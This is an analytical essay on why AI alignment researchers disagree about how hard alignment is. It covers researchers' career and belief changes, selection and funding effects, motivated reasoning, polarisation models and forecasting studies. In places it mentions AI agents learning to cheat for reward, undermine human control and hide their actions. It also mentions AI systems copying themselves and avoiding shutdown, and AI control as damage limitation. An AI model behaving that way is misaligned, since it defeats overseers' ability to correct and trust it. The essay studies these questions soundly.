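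His other main reason is that companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which he thinks may teach them to undermine human control and hide what they have done. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He had long regarded this as a theoretical possibility, but said recent incidents showed it was more than that.

None of these reasons is an obstacle he met while doing theory at ARC. If theorists become pessimistic because they keep running into such obstacles, we would expect him to mention some. This is only moderate evidence against that explanation, since people don't always notice what influenced them.

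Christiano turned to theory without great faith in it. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he puts ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He also expects RLHF to break down at some point. Wiblin describes ARC's research as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely, so its existence is little evidence of how hard Christiano thought alignment was in 2021.

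Some reports make his change look larger than it was. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He was an optimist compared with Yudkowsky. But one reader of his statement, who remembered him as an optimist, also quoted his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment, in which he was "extremely unhappy" about a significant risk of trouble.

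His alarm does seem to have influenced one change of work. He said he joined the board because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. In a statement published by the OpenAI Foundation, he added that rapid progress and the continuing difficulty of alignment had made its safety committee's work more important. This resembles MIRI's turn to policy, where growing pessimism also led to work on institutions rather than to a new technical method. His new position may also affect what he says. Some readers thought he had softened the statement because he was now a director. If so, it may understate how worried he is.

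### New methods without new optimism

In 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to what Nanda and his colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), researchers start with a specific safety problem, such as detecting a model's hidden goals, and choose a related task on which they can measure progress. They then try simple tools before complicated ones. The simple tools include probes, which are small classifiers that detect signs of a concept in a network's activity, and steering, which means adding to that activity to change what the model does.

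Nanda's risk estimates from 2021 and 2026 don't suggest that he became more optimistic, though they are not directly comparable. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his move to pragmatic interpretability might conclude that he had, because Arb Research's reviewers classify full reverse-engineering, his earlier goal, as preparation for the worst case. But the case for pragmatic interpretability depends on how quickly researchers can produce useful tools, and someone could accept it whether they thought alignment was easy or hard.

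Buck Shlegeris moved further, from MIRI to experimental work. He later co-founded Redwood Research, where he and his colleagues developed AI control. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, so he evidently does not think alignment is easy, even after years of experiments.

We can't tell from that estimate whether he has become more or less worried since he left MIRI. He may have been a pessimist who thought experiments were the best way to deal with a dangerous problem. AI control suits such a person because its purpose is to limit the damage if alignment fails. He was also at MIRI while it was focused on engineering-heavy projects, so he may have been closer to experimental work than the institute's reputation suggests. Hubinger also went from MIRI to experimental work, and he has stayed worried about the same hard problems.

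### Which change came first

The table lists each change of work separately, because Dalrymple and Christiano changed theirs more than once.

| Researcher | Change of work | Change of belief | Which came first | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Led work on formal guarantees by 2023 | More pessimistic from 2016 | Belief | A new agency offered him a programme |
| Dalrymple | Cut part of the programme in November 2025 and left as director in spring 2026 | Much more optimistic, announced in January 2026 | Unclear | Faster AI progress; a fixed term |
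| Garriga-Alonso | Quit in December 2025 | More optimistic by November 2025 | Belief | He thought enough other people were working on alignment |
| Christiano | Moved to theory in 2021 | More alarmed by September 2026 | Work | Faster AI progress and new incidents explain the alarm |
| Christiano | Joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 | More alarmed by September 2026 | Belief, by his own account | The chance to influence a leading company |
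| Nanda | Moved to pragmatic interpretability in 2025 | No clear change | Only the work clearly changed | Simpler tools promised quicker results |
| Shlegeris | Left MIRI and took up experiments | Unknown; still very worried in 2026 | Unclear | Changes in MIRI's own research |

The change in belief came first in three of the seven rows, which gives some support to the idea that beliefs can drive a change of work. But only Garriga-Alonso changed his technical work soon after changing his mind about difficulty. Christiano is the only person listed whose work clearly changed first, and he attributes his later alarm to events outside his research.

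Rapid progress in AI is a common cause of several of these changes. Dalrymple decided that his programme needed a different plan because language models had improved, and his conversations with them also changed his view of alignment. If he had published only the dates, readers might have thought that one change had caused the other.

These researchers also fit the usual stereotypes poorly. By 2026 the former director of a programme on mathematical proof put the chance of extinction at 5–8%, while Shlegeris, who studies real models, put the chance of a takeover at about 35%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a takeover need not kill everyone, but going by the general pattern, the former director would be expected to give the higher one.

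A handful of public converts can't establish how often beliefs change before methods and how often after, because some kinds of change attract far more attention than others. Suppose 50 researchers change their methods because they have changed their minds, while 200 take up a new method and slowly come to think differently. If half of the first group announce the change, but only 2% of the second group notice it and write about it, a careful reader would find 25 cases in which beliefs changed first and 4 in which methods did. The reader would conclude that beliefs usually change first, although methods changed first in four out of five cases.

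The reasons people give are also less reliable than the dates. Dalrymple described his three periods after the third had begun, and a person who has just returned to an old belief may remember it as better justified than it was. His early comments on LessWrong show that he was an optimist then, but not why he stopped. Garriga-Alonso's history is easier to trust because he described his worries while he still had them and published his new argument before he resigned. Still, he may have wanted to leave for other reasons and found the optimistic argument more persuasive as a result.

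Researchers who change their minds but continue the same work are the hardest to count. Leike became more optimistic during 2025 and kept leading alignment research at Anthropic. His change of mind is known because he wrote an essay about it, which most researchers in his position would have no reason to do. Nobody can tell whether Garriga-Alonso's response to such a change of mind was typical or rare without knowing how many others changed their minds and kept doing the same work.

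## Recruitment, funding, departure and motivated reasoning

Two research schools can differ sharply in pessimism even if nobody in either has changed their mind. For example, 200 newcomers to alignment might include 100 pessimists, who think the problem is hard, and 100 optimists, who don't. Sixty of the pessimists and ten of the optimists join a theory group, and everyone else runs experiments. Later, half of the theory group's pessimists decide that the work is hopeless and leave, much as MIRI's leaders turned away from technical research. Half of the optimists running experiments then leave, as Garriga-Alonso did, because they think others can finish the job.

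| | Pessimists in the theory group | Pessimists among experimenters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After everyone joins | 60 of 70 (86%) | 40 of 130 (31%) | 55 points |
| After the theorists' departures | 30 of 40 (75%) | 40 of 130 (31%) | 44 points |
| After the experimenters' departures | 30 of 40 (75%) | 40 of 85 (47%) | 28 points |

The departures lower the share of pessimists in the theory group from 86% to 75%, and by the end the gap has halved, although none of the 200 people has changed their mind. Someone who surveyed the theory group before and after the departures might wrongly conclude that theorists were becoming more hopeful. The gap would have widened if the group had instead lost its ten optimists to AI companies, because everyone left in it would be a pessimist.

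The first row could arise because pessimists chose theory or because the group's leaders preferred applicants who agreed with them. A survey of members would give the same numbers either way, but a record of all applicants and their beliefs when they applied would help distinguish the two explanations.

Surveys of working researchers probably miss people who think alignment is extremely hard or extremely easy, because they may see technical research as futile or unnecessary. Including them would not necessarily make the average answer more accurate, since people who gave up on the subject early have usually spent less time thinking about it.

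### Who applies and who gets hired

Some people on LessWrong explain the gap by what newcomers had read. Many came to alignment through Yudkowsky's essays on rationality or his Harry Potter novel, and those who found his case convincing competed for a small number of safety jobs. In their view, people who had studied deep learning or neuroscience closely could see the weaknesses in Yudkowsky's case and stayed more optimistic.

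The evidence for this is thin. Field found only a slight link between worry and unfamiliarity with empirical machine learning, and either could cause the other. Training in machine learning also doesn't reliably prevent alarm, since the median risk estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey of machine learning researchers was 10%. The claim also depends on who the comparison group is, because experts in deep learning might worry less than MIRI's readers and still worry more than most of the public.

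Training could also teach people what counts as a respectable argument. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't really consider literal extinction as a possible outcome, because it is harder to argue for under more conservative standards of evidence. A researcher who gives a probability of extinction in a survey may not hold a stable view on it. If this account is right, the same training leads people to prefer experiments and to discount the most extreme risks, which would make it a common cause of method and belief.

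A study of how people enter the field would have to ask about their beliefs first and their work later. *predicting research interest in ai alignment* describes interviews that come fairly close. The interviewers asked AI researchers whether they would work on alignment, then emailed them five or six months later to ask whether the conversation had lastingly affected their beliefs and whether they had done anything new as a result. To be informative about the different schools, such a study would also need to ask which kind of alignment work appealed to people and in which direction their beliefs had moved, since a yes-or-no question about lasting effects doesn't show whether someone became more pessimistic or more optimistic.

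Employers also sort researchers by belief. MIRI has said that its staff share a loose set of intuitions, and AI companies put off people who think building powerful AI is reckless. If worried people avoid AI companies, those companies' staff will tend to agree that the risk is manageable, and outsiders may mistake that agreement for considered expert judgement. The sorting is far from complete, though. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit partly because he was alarmed, and Hubinger works at Anthropic although he thinks extinction is a serious possibility.

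### Does the field work where progress is easy?

The best-known account of selection within alignment is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which compares the field to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, and that few of those problems are likely to decide whether humanity survives.

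He illustrated this with two invented newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors give a false picture. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and keeps going. Funders can see Bob's results much more easily than they can judge whether the results matter, so they keep paying him.

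Modest differences in funding could reshape a field this way. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year funders renew half of the first group and 80% of the second. After three years, about 13 people are still working on hard problems and 51 on easy ones, so 80% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems. This would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones to work on, as Wentworth acknowledged.

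Selection is only part of Alice's story, because her method also changed her belief. She learned how hard the problem was by working on it, and that made her leave. If many people follow her path, the field loses people soon after they become pessimistic. Those who stay with hard problems may be the few who think they have a promising approach, and they could be more hopeful than Alice when surveyed.

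Wentworth also thought that AI companies choose theorists whose views suit their plans. He imagined a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's views are incompatible with racing, but Paul's, on a generous reading, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts a version of Paul's views that is more favorable to racing than what Paul himself believes. The names clearly refer to real people, but Wentworth offered no evidence of how any real company had decided. A company might also prefer a prosaic researcher because it can test his proposals on the models it already has.

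Wentworth did not think selection explained everything, because he also saw individual newcomers turn away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that tampered sensors could make a failure undetectable, which would rule out trial and error. She briefly wonders how to do without accurate feedback, has no idea where to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she might justify this by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that later AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether her work is useful, because the people around her treat it as useful.

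He blamed recruitment for much of this. Student effective altruism groups had been bringing in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, but he thought progress on the central problems required roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He wanted the field to recruit people at that level and let them form a mostly separate community.

Reviewers were divided on the essay about a year later. One gave it −4 points and said Wentworth had got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in the MATS training programme. This reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, since people should work on problems they can solve. Most of the essay seemed to this reviewer to be someone who likes physics-style research complaining that other people have different tastes. The same reviewer agreed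 that staff at AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy. Another reviewer gave the essay +4 and found its account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers could do excellent work by following their curiosity without confronting the whole problem.

The history of AI gives Wentworth's critics some support. For years some specialists in language and vision insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of those fields, while the networks kept improving at the tasks. But those researchers could test their systems on the tasks they cared about. Alignment researchers can't yet test whether their methods work on a superintelligence, so they can disagree about whether Bob is making progress.

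The streetlight effect can apply to theorists too. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because people could make progress on them immediately, and a mathematician who has proved several theorems has tangible results, just as Bob does. Theorists also lack a reliable signal that their results will ever be useful. Wentworth partly allowed for this when he said that theorists were not the only people who could make progress on hard problems.

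His essay contains no data on grants or careers, so it shows how selection could work but not how much of it happens. A funder could find out by following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. If the two groups held similar beliefs when they applied, any later difference in how many were still doing theory would be mostly due to money.

### Selected experts and selected arguments

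Experts who have studied an argument closely may be a biased sample even when nobody hires them. The economist Philip Trammell made this case in a passage reposted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* People who hear an unusual claim decide whether to look into it, and those who find the first arguments weak drop out. The rest raise objections, hear a second round of arguments, and decide again. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on its strength and partly on chance. After several rounds, most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, partly because those who doubted it left. A random group who had to hear all the arguments might mostly reject it.

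Long arguments make the problem worse. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each person has an independent 80% chance of accepting each step. Only about 11% of people will accept the whole argument. Yet whichever step a sceptic rejects, 80% of people will think she is wrong about it, so believers will feel very secure in their view.

This matters for agent foundations because its case for pessimism is long and few people have followed all of it. But the mechanism would apply equally to a long argument for optimism, and a filtered group can be right. The person who reposted the passage pointed out that if a few exceptional people do most of the important thinking in a field, a small group that has seen something others missed will look much like a small group misled by filtering. To tell them apart, someone could pay randomly chosen people with suitable training to study the whole argument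 and its best rebuttals, then compare their conclusions with those of people who had chosen to study it.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has argued that a similar selection affects the arguments about AI risk. People who believe AI is very dangerous have spent years looking for arguments that it is and spreading the best ones. Sceptics have had less reason to work on answering them. So a newcomer who compares the published arguments may find the case for high risk stronger than it would seem if both sides had worked equally hard.

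A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that both sides have equally good cases and that each argument's quality is a random number between 0 and 1. If the believers think of 20 arguments and publicise the best, its quality averages 0.95. If the sceptics think of only two, solely because they put in less effort, the quality of their best averages 0.67.

Selection can also work the other way, by hiding reasons to worry about AI. Someone who thinks of a convincing way for AI to cause a disaster may keep quiet for fear of giving people ideas, and companies have more reason to publicise safety methods that worked than ones that failed. Sempere's argument is a reason to look for the best unpublished replies from the side that looks weaker, but it doesn't establish which side would have the stronger case if all the arguments were available.

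MIRI has objected to judging its views by how people come to hold them. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that an idea deserves some extra doubt if it looks strange or crankish. But it argues that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It recommends studying the engineering instead. This is good advice for someone who can assess the arguments directly. It helps less if an outsider must rely on experts, or if the people who have worked through the arguments were already the most likely to accept them.

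### Charges of motivated reasoning

Each school has reasons to want its view of difficulty to be true. People at AI companies earn good salaries, like their colleagues, and would find it painful to conclude that their employer was endangering everyone, so they have a motive to believe that their methods will be enough. A theorist who has spent ten years on decision theory has a motive to believe that experiments can't solve the real problem, because otherwise those years may have achieved little. The theorist also has a motive to believe that the problem isn't hopeless, since theory would be as pointless for a hopeless problem as for an easy one.

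Critics of the whole field say safety researchers exaggerate the danger because their jobs and status depend on it. Others find this implausible because there are much easier ways to get rich or famous, and many safety researchers could find well-paid work elsewhere. AI developers also profit from playing down the same risks, so the charge of self-interest can be made equally well against either side and can't settle the dispute.

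Seth Herd worked on a US intelligence research programme about cognitive bias before moving to alignment. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, he reviews the psychology of these biases. He thinks they are mostly unconscious and could push people towards either optimism or pessimism. Some may want to look forward to a bright future, while others may be attached to a theory, a group or an image of themselves as willing to face doom.

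The studies he cites mostly concern politics. People typically rate an argument about 8–16% higher when it supports what they believe or want. They are also more likely to choose reading that agrees with them, with an average odds ratio of 1.92. In one experiment, people with strong views and a lot of knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disliked, mostly finding fault with them. Expertise usually doesn't reduce the bias, because it makes people better at defending a conclusion as well as at checking it.

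Herd then estimated how such biases might combine when someone frames a question, then selects, evaluates and remembers evidence, while relying on other people with the same biases. He calculated that a fairly careful scientist would end up about 70% confident when the evidence justified 50%. He stressed that the numbers were very rough, and his figures for framing and social influence are guesses. Without those two figures, his calculation gives about 56%. Even the 56% assumes that someone who rates an argument 12% higher will treat it as evidence 1.12 times as strong, which the studies don't show.

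His point about feedback seems stronger. Expert intuition is reliable in fields such as chess and firefighting, where the same patterns recur and people quickly find out when they are wrong. Experimenters get quick feedback on their ideas about today's models, and theorists get quick feedback on whether a proof is valid. Neither school gets such feedback on how hard it will be to align a much more capable system, so motives can easily influence what both believe about this question, which is the one they disagree on.

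### Telling motive from honest inference

Showing both schools the same result and seeing who moves less can't detect motivated reasoning. The theorist described earlier barely changed his credence when a team fixed a misbehaving model, because he expected such fixes to work even if alignment was hard. Another theorist might end up with the same credence because he dislikes the good news and discounts it, even though he would find the fix reassuring on calm reflection. An observer couldn't determine from their answers which theorist's reasoning was motivated.

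*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* generalizes this point. For anyone whose wishes affect their beliefs, there is a possible person with no such wishes, but different starting beliefs, who would reach the same conclusions whatever the evidence. So when two people react differently to the same evidence, that doesn't establish that either is biased. For the same reason, a theorist can't show that he is unbiased by describing consistent starting beliefs that would justify his conclusion.

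Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoided the problem by changing the order in which people received information. An ideal reasoner should reach the same conclusion from the same facts, whatever their order. But if learning one fact gives people a reason to want a certain answer, that fact should affect them more when they learn it first, because it can influence how they interpret the rest.

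In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, people in the United States read about real ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians tended to support them. Participants followed their own party's endorsements closely, but seeing an endorsement before the arguments rather than after them made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

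Having to argue for a position therefore biased people's reading more than belonging to a party did. If this carries over to alignment, the researchers most at risk of biased reading are those who regularly defend a research programme in public, whichever school they belong to. That is a large extrapolation from voters who read about ballot propositions for a few minutes, and a researcher who has defended a position for years may also have learned something by doing so.

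A training programme could run a version of the experiment by randomly assigning newcomers to theoretical or experimental projects. Everyone would read the same results, but half the newcomers would learn their assignment before reading and half afterwards. They would all then estimate how hard alignment is. If estimates differed between the two kinds of project mainly among newcomers who learned their assignment before reading, the difference would be hard to explain as honest inference.

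### How a community can divide without bad motives

Researchers can also end up in opposing camps without wishful thinking, if they trust evidence less when it comes from people who disagree with them. O'Connor and Weatherall model this mathematically in *Scientific Polarization* (2017). Their example is Lyme disease. Doctors who broadly share the aim of helping patients have split over whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, and each camp largely discounts the other's evidence despite having access to it.

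In the model, scientists choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Action B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A, and in fact it is better. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better and then repeats these steps:

1. She takes whichever action she thinks is better, a fixed number of times.
2. She shares her results honestly with everyone.
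3. She updates on her own results in full, and on each colleague's results according to how much she trusts the colleague.

Trust depends on the distance d between two scientists' credences and on a number m that sets how quickly distrust grows. If Jill hears about evidence E, her confidence that the report is accurate is

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)),

where P(E) is the probability she gave to E beforehand. When d × m reaches 1, this equals P(E), so the report changes nothing and she is ignoring her colleague.

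Suppose B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and m is 2. Ian's credence that B is better is 60%, and Jill's is 20%. Ian therefore tries B ten times and has seven successes, which raises his credence to 88%. If Jill trusted him completely, hers would rise to 56% and she would start trying B herself. But their credences started 40 points apart, so she gives his report only a 26% chance of being accurate, and her credence rises to just 27%. The gap between them is now 61 points, and with m at 2 she ignores anyone more than 50 points away. She also keeps using A, which gives her no evidence about B, so the two can no longer come to agree, even though Ian's results moved both of them in the right direction.

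Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulated communities polarised, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. They warned against taking these percentages too seriously, because the results depend on which settings a modeller tries. They also counted a community as polarised even if only one member held out. Every community reached a consensus when m was 0, so that everyone trusted everyone. All of them also did when m was 1, but took two or three times as long on average.

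Parts of this model fit alignment well. What researchers believe affects what they work on, which affects the evidence they produce. The scientists in the model are all equally honest and competent, so a split doesn't prove that either camp is stupid or corrupt. Steinhardt's description of engineers and philosophers who dismiss each other's work also sounds like a high value of m.

Other parts of the model fit alignment research badly. Jill doubts whether Ian's results are accurate, but alignment researchers usually accept each other's results and dispute what they imply. Hubinger, for example, is less reassured than Leike by current models' good behaviour, for a reason that would apply equally if a pessimist had run the tests. The model also assumes that people can repeat an action many times and see whether it succeeded, which nobody can do with aligning a superintelligence. Nor does it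 determine which school is Jill, since each could say that the other is refusing to try the better approach.

Distrust is sometimes wise. O'Connor and Weatherall cite the tobacco industry, which set up a research committee in 1954 to spread misleading results about smoking. Someone who suspects AI companies of publishing only reassuring findings has a similar reason to discount those findings. But that reason depends on the companies' incentives, so it would not justify distrusting an independent researcher for being optimistic.

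In a later model, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), scientists hold several beliefs and decide whom to trust by comparing all of them. This model fits a research school better, since a school's members tend to agree about much more than one question. A theorist who disagrees with an experimenter about timelines and government competence might then discount the experimenter's evidence about alignment, even if the subjects are largely unrelated. Carlsmith describes something similar when he suggests that a general judgement about Yudkowsky links people's answers to separate questions.

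Distrust is only one possible cause of a lasting split. According to *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a community can also divide because people want to act like those around them, and the two causes call for almost completely different remedies. O'Connor and Weatherall suggested that neutral reviewers might help if the cause is distrust. If it is conformity, anonymous surveys might help more, because researchers could disagree with their colleagues in private. Both models show only that a split could arise in these ways. To test for distrust in alignment, someone could ask researchers to rate the same experimental result with different names on it. If theorists found it more convincing under a theorist's name, and experimenters under an experimenter's, that would be evidence of such distrust in alignment.

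## Controlled studies of how belief and method affect each other

A polarisation model can show how a research community might split, but measuring how strongly belief and method influence each other requires studies of real people. The ideal study would randomly assign new alignment researchers to theoretical or experimental work and track what they came to believe. Several studies in related fields have some of these features, and one of them concerns AI risk.

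### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Everyone read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

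The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Not all of this change came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

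FRI also asked participants to look for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

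Better questions are hard to find, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 25% and Ben puts it at 1%, and both think METR has a 50% chance of finding these abilities. If METR finds them, Anna will move to 35% and Ben to 1.8%. If it doesn't, Anna will move to 15% and Ben to 0.2%. The gap between them will then be either 33.2 or 14.8 points, which averages 24, the same as now. As long as Anna's estimate stays above Ben's, they can expect the result to narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about how likely METR is to find the abilities. In a larger FRI tournament the year before, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction, so news from the next few years could do little to settle their dispute.

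You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to that tournament found both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred. Because both groups made this error, it is weak evidence about which of them was right about extinction.

The METR question runs until 2030. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant but doesn't settle it, because an AI can break into computers without having all the abilities the question covers. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but expected to change their estimates if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in practice, and the attack is that kind of evidence. FRI could ask the same 22 people again to see whether their estimates have changed.

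The two groups' most informative questions also differed. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Good news about alignment might therefore reassure the concerned participants but barely change the sceptics' views.

The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and they were more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Much of the disagreement was about when things would go wrong. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population, the medians were much closer, at 30%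 for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had emerged. The same might be true inside a research school, where a theorist could learn more from one colleague's change of mind than from a rival's experiment.

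The project tested whether sustained argument changes beliefs. FRI did not assign anyone to a way of working and had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so it could not test whether method changes belief. Most researchers in both agent foundations and prosaic alignment would probably have counted as concerned, so the divide between sceptics and concerned participants does not correspond to a split between the two schools. The result still makes it less likely that researchers absorb their school's view of difficulty just by hearing its arguments. If a school does change its members' beliefs, it may do so through years of practice or through whom they come to trust.

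### Many teams with the same data

A different kind of study tests whether researchers' existing opinions affect how they work. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams of social scientists use the same international survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care.

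The 161 researchers stated their attitudes to immigration before they analysed anything. Each team then reproduced part of an earlier study that had found no effect, submitted a plan for its own analysis, and carried it out. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of their results, so nobody needed a striking finding to publish.

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some gave separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with these data in 12. Researchers' expertise, attitudes and prior beliefs explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates.

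Some of this variation arose because the teams were testing different hypotheses, as Engzell (2023) pointed out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. The data covered six areas of policy and at least two ways of measuring immigration, so a team that studied pensions and a team that studied housing could reach different answers and both be right. The same is largely true of alignment researchers who mean different things by "hard".

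Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and concluded that attitudes had mattered after all. They classified 31 teams as favouring immigration, 9 as opposing it and 31 as moderate. On average, teams that favoured immigration estimated that it slightly increases support for social policies (+0.014), while teams that opposed it estimated a slight reduction (−0.019). This difference is small compared with the spread of all estimates, a tenth of which fell below −0.071 and another tenth above +0.052. But when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience, statistical skill and team size, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085. An increase of that size would move an estimate from the 16th percentile to the 63rd.

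They traced about two thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices, including whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by yearly net migration, and whether to combine the questions about different policies into one score. Only opposed teams used the combinations that tended to give the most negative results, and only favourable teams used those that tended to give the most positive ones. Other participants, who read descriptions of the analyses without seeing the results, rated the moderate teams' designs highest.

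Borjas and Breznau argued that the 2022 analysis had missed this pattern because it held the teams' modelling choices constant. If attitudes affect results through those choices, holding them constant hides the effect. Similarly, a study of whether exercise prevents heart attacks would miss any benefit that comes from lowering blood pressure if it compared only people with the same blood pressure.

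### The dispute over the reanalysis

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but objected to how Borjas and Breznau had coded the teams' disciplines. Four teams were each alone in their category, so the adjustment for discipline fit their averages exactly and they contributed nothing to the estimated effect of attitudes. These teams had produced 80 estimates that went against the claim of bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

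The effect also appears only after the adjustment for discipline. A commentary on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports Auspurg and Brüderl's complaint that nobody had explained why differences between disciplines would mask an effect in the raw data. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 versions and found an effect in 88%, using a looser threshold for significance. Each side therefore found support for its own conclusion in the analyses it considered reasonable.

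In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied that they had made a coding error and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) added that their critics had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which suggested that the checks might be biased too. But the critics may have found fault every time because they choose studies that already look doubtful to them.

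The evidence that attitudes influenced these results is therefore weak. The raw difference is small, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the conclusion depends on how the analysis handles four teams. A moderate effect is still possible, since 71 teams are too few to detect one reliably. It is also unclear which answer a biased researcher would want. A reader of the commentary noted that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes.

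The study tests whether prior opinions affect only one narrow part of method, how researchers analyse a dataset. Nobody assigned the opinions at random, so even a robust association could have another cause. Alignment researchers have far more freedom than these teams did, because they choose the question, the model and the test. They also have no agreed measure of how hard it will be to align a much more capable system. Their beliefs could therefore have a larger influence on what they find, and that influence would be harder to detect.

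A closer imitation is possible with present models. Organisers could give theorists and experimenters the same transcripts and training records, ask each team to predict how often the model will misbehave in unfamiliar situations, and then run the tests. This would show whether beliefs about difficulty affect predictions, and whose predictions are more accurate. Theorists who expect trouble only from much stronger systems could still say the results were irrelevant.

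### Psychotherapists and their preferred treatments

Psychologists have for decades studied a similar problem called researcher allegiance, a researcher's preference for a particular treatment. When investigators compare two therapies, the one they prefer tends to do better. Winter (2010), in *allegiance revisited*, cites a 1999 paper in which measures of allegiance explained 69% of the variation in outcomes between therapies.

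Later estimates are much lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The correlation varied with whether the meta-analysts themselves favoured the idea that allegiance causes bias.

*The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that a researcher's allegiance to a therapy may also come from earlier trials that found it works better. Similarly, an alignment experimenter's optimism could come from a run of successful fixes.

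In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two explanations by looking only at therapies that seem equally effective. They found 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If researchers preferred whatever worked better, allegiance should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation. However, they judged allegiance from the published reports. Investigators normally finish a report after seeing the results, so a good result could have made them sound more enthusiastic.

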